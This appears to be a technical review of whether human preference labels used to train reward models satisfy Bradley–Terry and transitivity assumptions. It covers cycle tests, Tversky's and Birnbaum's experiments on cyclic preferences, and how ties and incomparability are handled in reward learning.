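Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of choosing A over B are ℓ(A, B) = r(A) − r(B). When these log-odds are added around a loop of comparisons, such as A to B to C and back to A, the rewards cancel and the sum is zero. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states that if every probability is strictly between 0 and 1, and a chain of compared pairs connects any two responses, then rewards whose differences equal the log-odds exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop.

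If the rewards exist, the sum around the loop A, B, C is (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)). Each reward is added once and subtracted once, so the total is zero. The same holds for a loop of any length.

Conversely, suppose every loop sums to zero. Pick any response Z and set r(Z) = 0. For each other response X, follow a chain of compared pairs from X to Z, and let r(X) be the sum of the log-odds along it. Any two chains from X to Z give the same sum. Going from X to Z by one chain and back by the other is a closed walk, and its total is the difference between the two sums. That total is zero because a closed walk breaks up into loops, which sum to zero, and steps taken in both directions, which cancel.

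These rewards give the right log-odds. If raters have compared X with Y, we can get from X to Z by stepping to Y and then following Y's chain. So r(X) = ℓ(X, Y) + r(Y), which means r(X) − r(Y) = ℓ(X, Y). Choosing a different Z would add the same constant to every reward.

If raters have compared every pair, checking loops of three responses is enough, because direct comparisons divide any longer loop into loops of three. Otherwise longer loops must be checked too, as with cycles of strict preference. If each response appears in only one comparison, as in many preference datasets, there are no loops. Rewards can then be chosen separately for each pair to fit any probabilities, so the data can't be used to test the criterion without assumptions about how similar responses are related.

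The criterion also has a form without logarithms. He and Natenzon give it as the product rule, which R. Duncan Luce proved equivalent to Bradley–Terry in 1959:

p(A, B) × p(B, C) × p(C, A) = p(B, A) × p(C, B) × p(A, C).

If the three choices are independent, the left side is the probability of the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and the right side is that of the reverse cycle. Bradley–Terry thus allows individual labels to form cycles but predicts that both directions are equally common. Labels for three equally good responses would form a cycle a quarter of the time. In the running example, the two cycles have probabilities 8/27 and 1/27, and the logarithm of their ratio is the cycle sum, 3 ln 2.

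### Transitive data that Bradley–Terry cannot fit

Suppose the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C, and 1.5 for A over C. The probabilities are about 0.731, 0.731 and 0.818. The last is the largest, so strong transitivity holds. But the log-odds around the cycle sum to 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 rather than 0, so no Bradley–Terry rewards fit. Rewards that matched the first two log-odds would put A 2 above C, and would predict that A beats C with probability 0.88 instead of 0.82.

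A different curve could fit these data with one score per response. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 work if a gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.731 and a gap of 2 gives 0.818. With four or more responses, however, strong transitivity doesn't guarantee that any curve based on score differences will fit. Under such a curve, if A beats B more often than C beats D, then u(A) − u(B) > u(C) − u(D). Rearranging gives u(A) − u(C) > u(B) − u(D), so A must also beat C more often than B beats D, which strong transitivity alone doesn't require.

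Xing offers raters' limited attention as one explanation for log-odds like these. In this model, the log-odds for a pair equal the true difference in reward times an attention factor, plus any bias towards one of the two. If there is no bias and the factor is the same for every pair, the cycle sums are still zero and only the scale of the rewards changes. If the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the factor is 0.75 for A and C but 1 for the other two pairs, the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1.5 for A over C.

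The size of the cycle sum is a poor indicator of a majority cycle. In the spelling example, suppose raters pick A over B 52% of the time. The log-odds are 2.94 for A over A′, 0 for A′ over B and −0.08 for B over A, which sum to 2.86. This is larger than the running example's 2.08, even though the majorities here are transitive.

Real cycle sums are never exactly zero, because each probability is estimated from a limited number of votes. Xing tested whether the cycle sums in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, were larger than chance would produce. The items were the models, not individual responses. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes, and keeping the largest connected group, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of their weighted sum of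 squares. In 2,000 simulations from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model, this share averaged 2.5% and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

The misfit was real but small, a loss of about 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and no single loop of three stood out. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06. The data also pooled votes from many people and prompts, so the test can't identify the source of the misfit.

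### Drawing winners and losers independently

Pukdee and colleagues connect Bradley–Terry to the way a dataset is put together. Suppose that, for a given prompt, a developer draws a winning response from one distribution and independently draws a losing response from another. Write p₊(A) for the probability of drawing A as a winner and p₋(A) for the probability of drawing it as a loser. The odds that A beats B in the resulting data are

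p₊(A) p₋(B) / (p₊(B) p₋(A)).

The odds of choosing A over B equal p₊(A)/p₋(A) divided by p₊(B)/p₋(B). The log-odds are therefore a difference of two rewards, so Bradley–Terry fits exactly, with r(A) = ln(p₊(A) / p₋(A)).

For example, suppose the winner is A, B or C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the loser is A, B or C with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The rewards of A, B and C are then ln 3, 0 and −ln 3, so A beats B with odds of 3 to 1 and C with odds of 9 to 1.

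Conversely, any probabilities that fit Bradley–Terry could have come from independent draws. For any distribution of losers that gives every response some chance, multiplying each probability by e^r and rescaling so that they sum to one gives a distribution of winners that reproduces the original choice probabilities. The real dataset may have been produced differently, and it may contain some pairs much more often than independent draws would produce them.

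In the running example, winners and losers cannot be independent draws if raters judge every pair equally often. Among the comparisons that B loses, A wins twice as often as C, so independence would require p₊(A) to be twice p₊(C). By the same reasoning, the comparisons that A loses would require p₊(C) to be twice p₊(B), and those that C loses would require p₊(B) to be twice p₊(A). Together, these conditions would make p₊(A) eight times itself, which is impossible because A wins some comparisons and p₊(A) is therefore not zero.

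Developers can make winning and losing responses independent, for instance by taking winners from a strong language model and losers from a weak one. The reward for a response is then the logarithm of the probability that the strong model writes it divided by the probability that the weak model does. A perfect fit here reflects how the two models differ, so the reward measures quality only to the extent that the strong model's typical responses are better.

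Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley–Terry may be a poor assumption when developers make each winner by editing the loser, since the two responses are then closely related. Raters also find these pairs the easiest to compare, like A and A′. A dataset that combines them with comparisons between very different responses is therefore likely to have nonzero cycle sums.

### Violations without cyclic preferences

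"Random utility" has a narrow and a broad sense, with quite different implications. In the narrow sense, each response has a fixed value plus independent, identically distributed noise, which implies strong transitivity. In the broad sense, each judgment follows a ranking drawn at random from a fixed distribution over rankings, which allows violations of even weak transitivity. Ann, Ben and Cem's rankings, in equal proportions, produce the running example.

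Independent noise can still produce cycles if its distribution differs between responses. Makhijani and Ugander give an example with three dice. Die A has faces 2, 2, 4, 4, 9, 9; die B has 1, 1, 6, 6, 8, 8; and die C has 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7. Each averages 5, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. If a rater's impressions of three responses varied like these dice, the majorities would form a cycle even though the rater always chose the response that seemed better at the time. With three independent values, the three probabilities can't all exceed about 0.618, so independent noise of any shape can't explain the running example's 2/3.

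Differences in taste between people can also look like differences in how hard options are to compare. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. These figures violate strong transitivity, perhaps because KitKat and fruit snacks are hard to compare. But a population in which everyone has a fixed ranking would give the same figures if 58% ranked KitKat first and fruit snacks last, 3% ranked KitKat first and M&M's last, 23% ranked fruit snacks first and M&M's last, and 16% ranked fruit snacks first and KitKat last.

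Tversky wrote that inconsistency alone cannot account for violations of weak transitivity. This is right if inconsistency means occasional errors in reporting one fixed ranking, with the rater still reporting each preference correctly more than half the time. But *Transitivity of preferences*, a 2011 reanalysis of Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, points out that such violations do not show that the rater ever had a cyclic preference, because the ranking itself may change between judgments.

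A different condition tests whether a mixture of rankings could explain the data. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with either one or two of the statements A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, because agreeing with all three or none would make a cycle. Averaging over rankings gives

1 ≤ p(A, B) + p(B, C) + p(C, A) ≤ 2.

Si calls this the triangle inequality, and notes that for up to five options, a mixture of rankings can produce the choice probabilities if and only if every triple satisfies it. The running example adds up to exactly 2, the maximum allowed, so fixed rankings can explain it. If A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2. The majority preferences are transitive, but no mixture of rankings produces these probabilities. To explain them, we have to suppose that some judgments come from a cyclic relation, that the pair on offer affects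 how raters judge it, or that different kinds of raters saw different pairs.

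## Are individual human raters transitive and consistent?

In most experiments, most people choose as if they had transitive preferences but sometimes slipped or changed their minds. A minority repeat the same cycle too often for slips to explain it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from choices between small gambles, many of which psychologists designed to provoke cycles. Researchers know much less about how people compare responses from language models, because the format of most preference datasets cannot show a cycle in one rater's choices.

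### Ignoring small differences

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, offered students choices between five gambles. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24 and otherwise nothing. Gambles b to e each paid 25 cents less than the one before and won slightly more often, ending with $4.00 at a probability of 11/24. Tversky printed each prize as a number but showed the probability only as the black part of a disc, so the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles was much harder to see than the difference in prize.

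Tversky expected some students to ignore a small difference in probability and choose the larger prize, but to choose the higher probability when the difference was large. Someone who follows this rule picks a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But the difference in probability between a and e is large, so they pick e over a, which completes a cycle.

Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a short preliminary test and invited back the eight whose answers showed signs of the pattern. They chose between each pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. Six violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the predicted direction. One picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but picked e over a 85% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain their own preferences satisfied it.

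Tversky was testing whether reliable cycles could occur at all, and he had screened the participants, so six in eight is not an estimate of how common such cycles are. The cycles also depended on the spacing of the options. Of 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the gaps in probability.

In another experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Fifteen of the 36 students passed the screening, and 31% of the triples in their majority choices were cyclic. Tversky calculated that chance variation around transitive preferences would have produced about 20%.

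Raters could judge text the same way. Suppose five explanations are ordered so that each is slightly livelier than the one before but contains one more trivial inaccuracy. A rater who forgives one extra inaccuracy but not four would prefer the livelier of any two neighbours, but would also prefer the first explanation to the last.

### Comparing one quality at a time

Tversky argued that people often compare two options on one quality at a time and add up the advantages and disadvantages, instead of scoring each option separately. With three qualities, A is better than B when

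φ₁(a₁ − b₁) + φ₂(a₂ − b₂) + φ₃(a₃ − b₃) > 0,

where a₁ is A's value on one of the qualities, b₁ is B's, and φ₁ is an increasing function that converts the difference into an advantage for A (or a disadvantage, if B is ahead). If every φ just multiplies the difference by a fixed weight, the sum equals A's weighted total minus B's. Each response then has a score of its own, and the preferences are transitive. Tversky proved that with three or more qualities, this is the only case in which the rule always avoids cycles.

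The three explanations of why the sea is salty illustrate the theorem. On each criterion, the best explanation gets 3 points, the second 2 and the third 1. For accuracy, liveliness and brevity, in that order, A gets 3, 1 and 2, B gets 2, 3 and 1, and C gets 1, 2 and 3. Each explanation totals 6, so a rater who adds the points finds them equally good.

Compared with B, A is one point ahead on accuracy, one point ahead on brevity and two points behind on liveliness. If a two-point gap counts for less than twice as much as a one-point gap, the rater prefers A to B and, by the same reasoning, B to C and C to A. If it counts for more than twice as much, the cycle reverses. In both cases the rater takes every difference into account. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares explanations of this kind with ones in which people ignore some of the information.

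Tversky thought that people are more likely to form an overall score for each option when they see the options one at a time. If so, asking raters to score responses separately may change their judgments as well as the format of the data.

### Cyclic preferences or changing rankings?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of preferences*, argued that neither Tversky's data nor most of the later literature shows that people have cyclic preferences. One problem was that Tversky's significance test assumed the misfit would follow a chi-square distribution, which is wrong when the hypothesis is a set of inequalities and the data fall outside the region they allow. After the psychologists Iverson and Falmagne corrected the test in 1985, only one of Tversky's violations of weak transitivity was still significant.

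The other problem is that a person can violate weak transitivity by switching between rankings, as Dora does in the running example. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested the triangle inequality, which every mixture of rankings satisfies. Only one of Tversky's eight students violated it significantly. The researchers also tested 107 data sets that pooled many people's choices. Twelve violated the inequality, but only four did so significantly, and a test at the 5% level might flag that many by mistake.

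Pooled data are weak evidence about individuals, so Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles within each of three sets of five. One set used Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, another offered cash prizes with equal expected values, and the third offered noncash prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Only one student violated the triangle inequality significantly, in both cash sets but not in the noncash set.

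The students' answers still contained plenty of cycles. The researchers divided each student's answers for a set of gambles into 20 rounds, with one answer per pair in each round. The number of cyclic triples ranged from 0 to 55 out of 200, where coin flips would give about 50. A mixture of rankings can produce these cycles because the ranking can change in the middle of a round. A reward model trained on these answers would therefore have cycles in its training data, whether or not any student had a cyclic preference.

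### Telling a cyclic preference from a slip

*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) shows that the triangle inequality can also mislead. Suppose a person has the cycle X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X a third of the time, the reverse cycle a third of the time, and the ranking X, Y, Z the rest of the time. The person's choice probabilities satisfy both weak transitivity and the triangle inequality, even though their preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

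Slips can have the opposite effect. Someone who always ranks X, Y, Z in that order might answer wrongly 10% of the time for X and Y, 10% for Y and Z, and 30% for X and Z. These error rates violate the triangle inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is above the limit of 2.

Birnbaum's true-and-error model uses repetition to separate these cases. The experimenter presents each pair twice in a short session, with other questions in between. The model assumes that true preferences stay the same within a session, so a person who changes their answer must have slipped. If e is the probability of a slip, the probability that the two answers differ is

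2e(1 − e),

because the person must slip on one occasion and not on the other. If 18% of answers change, then e = 0.1.

A person who ranks X, Y, Z in that order but slips on 10% of answers gives cyclic answers to the three pairs in 9% of rounds. They give the same cycle in both rounds of a session only 0.7% of the time, because they would have to make the same slips twice. Someone with the same slip rate who truly prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X repeats that cycle 53% of the time, because they only have to give six answers without a slip.

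To apply the model, a researcher counts how often each combination of answers occurs across the two rounds and uses these counts to estimate a slip rate for each pair and the share of each possible set of true preferences (six rankings and two cycles). The researcher then refits the model with both cycles ruled out. If the fit gets much worse, slips and changes of ranking between sessions are not enough to explain the data.

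In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, Birnbaum (2020) applied this method to an experiment in which 100 people chose between gambles with three equally likely prizes. In one set, X paid 15, 15 or 3 pounds, Y always paid 10, and Z paid 27, 5 or 5. Butler and Pogrebna, who designed the experiment, expected people to pick whichever gamble was more likely to pay more, which gives the cycle X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X.

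Nobody gave this cycle in both rounds, but 26 people gave the reverse cycle both times. The model estimated that 51% of participants truly had the reverse cycle, although the model fitted this set of gambles poorly. Three of the 11 sets gave convincing evidence of cyclic preferences, and the estimated share of participants with the reverse cycle averaged 18% across all 11.

Group data like these can't show whether a few people have cyclic preferences consistently or many people have them occasionally. In the 2021 experiment, Birnbaum therefore took four of the sets that had produced the most cycles and had 22 students judge each pair 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven students showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. One of them had the cycle X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X an estimated 95% of the time. Four others had the reverse cycle an estimated 8% to 33%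 of the time.

Another of the seven gave mostly transitive answers at first, but gave the cycle X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X every time in the last eight sessions. This student's choice frequencies over the whole experiment satisfied the triangle inequality for all four sets, so a test based on those frequencies alone would have missed the cycles.

Seven in 22 is probably much higher than the usual rate, since Birnbaum selected gambles that had already produced many cycles. Even when 220 other students judged the same four sets, the estimated share of cyclic preferences was only about 3%. *Risky decision making*, which also used a true-and-error model, found very few people with truly cyclic preferences, if any.

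Judging text may be more like making moral judgments than choosing between gambles. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, the choices of all 28 participants were compatible with noisy reports of a single transitive preference. That model performed poorly under tighter limits on the error rate, so the participants may have been transitive without being very reliable.

### How many cycles would chance produce?

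A rater who flips a coin for every pair produces a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. Four responses have six pairs and therefore 64 possible sets of answers, of which only 24 are rankings, so coin flips produce at least one cycle 62.5% of the time. With five responses, only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets are rankings, so the rate rises to about 88%. If half of all prompts had a cycle, that would be alarming with three responses per prompt, but with five it would show that raters did much better than chance.

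Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the Method of Paired Comparisons*, gave the standard way to summarize a full set of comparisons without ties. It starts from the number of circular triads, d. In every triple that isn't circular, exactly one response beats the other two. A response with w wins is the top of w(w − 1)/2 such triples, so adding this up over the responses and subtracting the sum from the total number of triples gives d. The coefficient of consistency is

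ζ = 1 − d / d_max,

where d_max, the largest possible number of circular triads among n responses, is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. A ranking has ζ = 1, and a set of answers with as many cycles as possible has ζ = 0.

For example, suppose that one of four responses beats the other three, which have one win each. Those three form a cycle, and no triple that includes the winner is circular, so d = 1. Since d_max is 2, ζ = 0.5. This is no better than chance, because coin flips also average one circular triad among four responses. Coin flips give an average ζ of 0.75 among three responses and 0.3 among nine, so a coefficient has to be compared with the chance value for the same number of responses. According to *circular function*, the documentation for a routine in the statistics language R, the usual chi-square test for circular triads may be inaccurate for fewer than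 eight items.

The number of cycles is a poor measure of how far a set of answers is from a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers the larger of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one circular triad, while preferring 0 to 101 creates 100. In both cases, reversing that one answer restores the ranking.

Few raters flip coins, so slips give a more realistic baseline. If a rater has a fixed ranking of three responses and slips with probability e on every pair, the probability of a cycle is

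(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

A cycle occurs when the rater slips only on the comparison between the best and worst responses, or slips on both of the other comparisons. The left side adds the probabilities of these two cases, and the sum is exactly half the probability that the rater reverses an answer when they see the same pair again. Raters probably slip less often when comparing the best response with the worst, which would make cycles rarer.

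### Which datasets can reveal a cycle?

A cycle in one rater's preferences can appear only if that rater separately judges every pair in a closed loop. Many datasets have only one pair per prompt, so there is no third response to complete a loop. In Chatbot Arena, for example, visitors compare two models' answers to a prompt they wrote themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected about 1,000 judgments, each between a response that used personal information about the participant and one that did not.

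Rankings, like those that Ouyang and colleagues collected, cannot contain cycles, however many responses are ranked. Neither can scores out of five, because numbers are already ordered. The absence of cycles in such data is therefore no evidence that the raters would have been transitive if they had judged the pairs one by one.

A large dataset can have several pairs per question and still be useless for testing whether individual raters are transitive. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combines 1.3 million human preferences between answers to about 300,000 questions. Most come from SHP-2, a collection of comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange. SHP-2's compilers inferred that readers preferred comment A to comment B if A had a higher score despite being posted later. These preferences can't form a cycle, because a comment would need a higher score than itself. They also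 reflect the votes of a crowd, and no individual rater compared the two comments. Jahan and colleagues tested only AI judges for cycles.

Their data also include about 3,300 expert judgments of six language models' answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench. Six answers make 15 pairs per question, or 1,200 pairs in total, so each pair received fewer than three judgments on average. Few experts will have judged all three pairs among any three answers, unless the pairs happened to be assigned that way.

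No published study appears to have had each rater judge every pair among three or more responses to a prompt and reported how often individual raters' answers were cyclic. Such a study would not need an unusual amount of labour, because three responses make only three pairs. Judging each pair twice, as a true-and-error model requires, would take six judgments per rater for each prompt.

### Do raters repeat their own judgments?

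A single choice can't violate asymmetry, so testing it means showing the rater the same pair again.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response in 68.0% of comparisons. They did so in 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had originally called one response much better, and in 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. Because of this inconsistency, the researchers used only the strong preferences to test their reward model.

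Strong preferences are probably more stable than slight ones, but these numbers are too small to show this. Even if the true rates were equal, a gap at least this wide would occur about one time in six. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some may have changed their answer to a tie without reversing their preference.

The three-day gap probably matters too. The students in Birnbaum's experiment saw each pair twice per session, and the median student gave the same answer 90% of the time. For 21 of the 22 students, answers tended to differ more between sessions that were further apart, as expected if preferences drift. A disagreement after three days may therefore be a change of mind.

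The 68.0% re-test agreement is lower than the 72.6% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison. If every disagreement in the re-test were a slip, and the slip rate e were the same for all pairs, e would be 0.2. Raters with transitive preferences would then give cyclic answers to 16% of triples. A developer who found cycles in one triple out of six would therefore need to retest the same raters on the same triples to learn whether any of their preferences were cyclic.

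## Are the preferences complete, or do forced choices hide ties and incomparability?

Raters who reverse an answer on seeing a pair again may have made a mistake or changed their minds, but they may also never have had a preference and picked a response only because the form required one. A form with two options records a choice for every pair, so the labels look complete whether or not the rater's preferences are.

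### Equal, nearly equal or incomparable

A rater may favour neither response for three reasons. The responses can be equal in value, as "red" and "green" are when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. One can be better by too little for the rater to notice, as when two cups of coffee differ by a grain of sugar. Or the responses can be incomparable, like the accurate explanation A and the charming story B for a rater who can't weigh accuracy against charm.

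The sweetening test, which comes from philosophy, checks whether two responses, A and B, are equal in value. If they are, anything better than A is also better than B. So the developer improves A slightly, for instance by correcting a spelling mistake, and asks the rater to compare again. If the rater prefers the improved A to the original but still doesn't prefer it to B, then A and B were not equal.

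That result fits both of the other reasons. The original A may have been slightly worse than B and the improved A slightly better, with both differences too small to notice. To rule this out, the developer also improves B and compares it with the original A. If the responses differ along a single scale, noticeably improving the better original must make it noticeably better than the other original. So a rater who prefers neither improved response to the other original is not just missing small differences. Intervals could not represent the spelling-mistake preferences for the same reason.

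With real raters, the test needs repeated judgments, and a weak result can mislead. For example, the inmates in Tversky and Russo's study often failed to identify the larger of two rectangles when the shapes differed, even though area is a single quantity.

### What a forced choice records

*Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) quotes an old recommendation that judges who cannot decide should "toss a mental coin". If raters do this, the labels split evenly whether the two responses are equal, nearly equal or incomparable, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to that pair alone gives both responses the same reward. Equal rewards are correct for equal responses and nearly correct for nearly equal ones.

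Forced choices between incomparable responses cause trouble once raters also compare a third response. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B, and between B and A′, a misspelled copy of A, but pick A over A′ 95% of the time. If the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting rewards put A about 0.66 above B and B about 0.66 above A′. The model then predicts that A beats B 66% of the time, although the raters have no preference between them.

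Raters may also break deadlocks by a rule. Someone who falls back on accuracy whenever it conflicts with charm will pick A over B every time. These labels look the same as those of a rater with a strong preference for A.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will appear irrational to an AI system that learns from the choices, because the person may choose at random and so sometimes reverse a choice. Random choices can also inflate estimates of slip rates. A rater who tosses a coin on 40% of pairs and makes no mistakes on the rest will reverse 20% of answers in a retest. A researcher who treated every reversal as a slip would estimate a slip rate of about 11%.

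Coin tosses can create cycles as well. If a rater finds A and B tied and B and C tied, tossing a coin for each tie produces a cycle a quarter of the time, whichever of A and C is chosen over the other.

### Transitivity with and without a tie option

Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, paid crowdworkers to judge which of two web pages was more relevant to a search query. One version of the task forced a choice, and another let workers call the pages equivalent. The study used 12 queries, with 12 pages for each. At least three workers judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority verdict, using workers' accuracy on test questions to break deadlocks. Few workers judged all three pairs in any triple of pages, so the results describe pooled verdicts and not individual workers.

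Each query had 220 triples of pages. The table gives averages over the 12 queries.

| Triples | Number per query | Transitive | How a triple can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 220 | 96% | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A |
| Ties allowed, all triples | 220 | 75% | Any of the three ways below |
| Ties allowed, no tie in the triple | 47 | 98% | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A |
| Ties allowed, one tie | 108 | 90% | A ~ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A |
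| Ties allowed, at least two ties | 65 | 32% | A ~ B, B ~ C, A ≻ C |

If verdicts were random, 75% of triples would be transitive with forced choices, but only 48% would be if a tie were a third, equally likely option, so the two overall rates are not directly comparable. The breakdown by number of ties is more informative, since triples with at least two ties account for 44 of the 55 failures per query.

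This pattern is what we would expect if judges call two pages equivalent whenever their difference in relevance is below a fixed threshold. Under this model, cycles are impossible. Failures with one tie are also impossible, because B ≻ C and C ≻ A would put B more than two thresholds above A, too far apart for A and B to tie. But failures with two ties should be common, because two unnoticeable differences can add up to a noticeable one.

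The model also roughly matches the study's numbers. With 12 pages spaced evenly in relevance, judges who miss gaps of up to two steps will call 32% of pairs tied, and 28% of the triples with at least two ties will be transitive. If they miss gaps of up to three steps, the figures are 45% and 39%. In the study, they were 39% and 32%.

However, incomparability predicts the same pattern of failures. If strict preference is transitive, B ≻ C and C ≻ A imply B ≻ A, so a triple can fail with two ties but not with one. Separating the two explanations would require something like a sweetening test, which the study did not include.

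Hui and Berberich favour a version of the threshold explanation in which the threshold differs between judges. Agreement between workers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 with forced choices and 0.25 with ties allowed. It fell to 0.07 when the researchers merged the two winning options and looked only at whether workers had called a tie.

Some of the ties hid differences that workers could detect. Of the pairs whose pages official assessors had graded differently, workers called almost a third equivalent. If workers in the forced-choice task had chosen at random on the pairs that others called tied, the triples with at least two ties would have produced about 16 cycles per query, but the actual number over all triples was 8. A forced choice can therefore record a weak preference that a tie option would lose, but the label doesn't show whether the worker had one.

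### Dropping, splitting or modelling ties

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues let people comparing video clips of an AI agent's behaviour say that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. The researchers counted the first answer as half a win for each clip and discarded the second. Developers still use both methods for ties. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares responses by a fixed sequence of criteria and discards ties, keeping only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts each tie as half a vote for each response.

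A third method is to predict ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use two extensions of Bradley–Terry. In Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, a rater declares a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α:

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − α).

Davidson's 1970 model allows ties by making the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities that A wins and that B wins, with all three probabilities summing to 1. The odds of A winning rather than B remain e^(r(A) − r(B)), as in Bradley–Terry.

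The choice of method affects the size of the fitted reward gaps. Suppose response A's true reward is 1 higher than response B's, and raters call equally good responses tied half the time. Under Rao and Kupper's model, A then wins 47.5% of comparisons, B wins 10.9%, and 41.5% are ties. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these data gives the following gaps.

| Treatment of ties | If raters follow Rao and Kupper | If raters follow Davidson |
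|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Count half a win each | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Forcing raters to toss a coin has the same average effect as counting half a win each. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive the resulting bias for Rao and Kupper's model. If the true gap is Δ and θ = e^α, the fitted gap is

Δ + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ))].

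With the threshold used in the table, this shrinks very small gaps by a quarter and no gap by more than 0.51. Because it changes the relative sizes of the gaps, developers can't undo it by lowering the penalty β in reinforcement learning, as they could with a uniform shrinkage such as Davidson's model implies here.

Dropping ties can also make a model overconfident. In experiments on translation and summarization, Chen and colleagues built "tied" pairs from outputs that an automatic score rated almost the same. Adding these pairs to ordinary direct preference optimization, with the slightly better output labelled as the winner, made the trained models worse. But a translation model trained only on clear preferences usually gave one output in a new tied pair a probability near 1 of beating the other. At one setting, its scores identified only 33% of tied pairs as ties, compared with 72% for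 a model trained on ties with Rao and Kupper's formula. The models that predicted ties performed about as well as those trained only on clear preferences and stayed closer to the original model.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models for this kind of overconfidence. Its 102 "Ties" prompts each have several equally valid answers, as the rainbow question does. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. The leading models listed in the paper scored between 67 and 91 out of 100, so even good reward models often separated equally valid answers too widely.

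A tie may be better evidence about the prompt than about the models that produced the responses. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, where 30–40% of votes are ties. Ties were 37% more likely than average on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but barely more likely between models with similar ratings. Ignoring ties when updating ratings slightly improved predictions. These results are a reason not to use ties to equalize two models' overall ratings, but it could still be right to give two correct answers to an easy question the same reward.

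With enough votes, how ties are counted may hardly affect ratings of whole models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) rates models from about 1.8 million votes and counts both ties and "both are bad" as half a win each. These ratings correlated at 0.999 with ratings based only on wins and losses. Reward-model training data rarely includes so many comparisons for any one response.

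### Recording incomparability

Few annotation forms have a separate label for incomparable responses. The form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) offers "tie" and "both bad / cannot judge" as separate answers, but the second still covers both pairs where both responses are wrong and pairs the rater can't assess.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) uses four labels: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. The paper models incomparability that comes from a real conflict between goals, which it distinguishes from incomparability caused by an unclear question or missing information.

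Their model gives each response a separate utility for each quality. It computes a score for each of the four labels, and a label's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. The score for "A is better" is half the sum of A's leads over B. The score for "equal" is a constant, and the score for "incomparable" rises as the leads on different qualities diverge. Suppose A is 3 points ahead on accuracy and 3 behind on charm. The leads cancel, so the two responses would have equal total utility. With one choice of the model's constants, the probability of "incomparable" for this pair is 94%, while the most likely label for two responses with identical utilities is "equal", at 48%.

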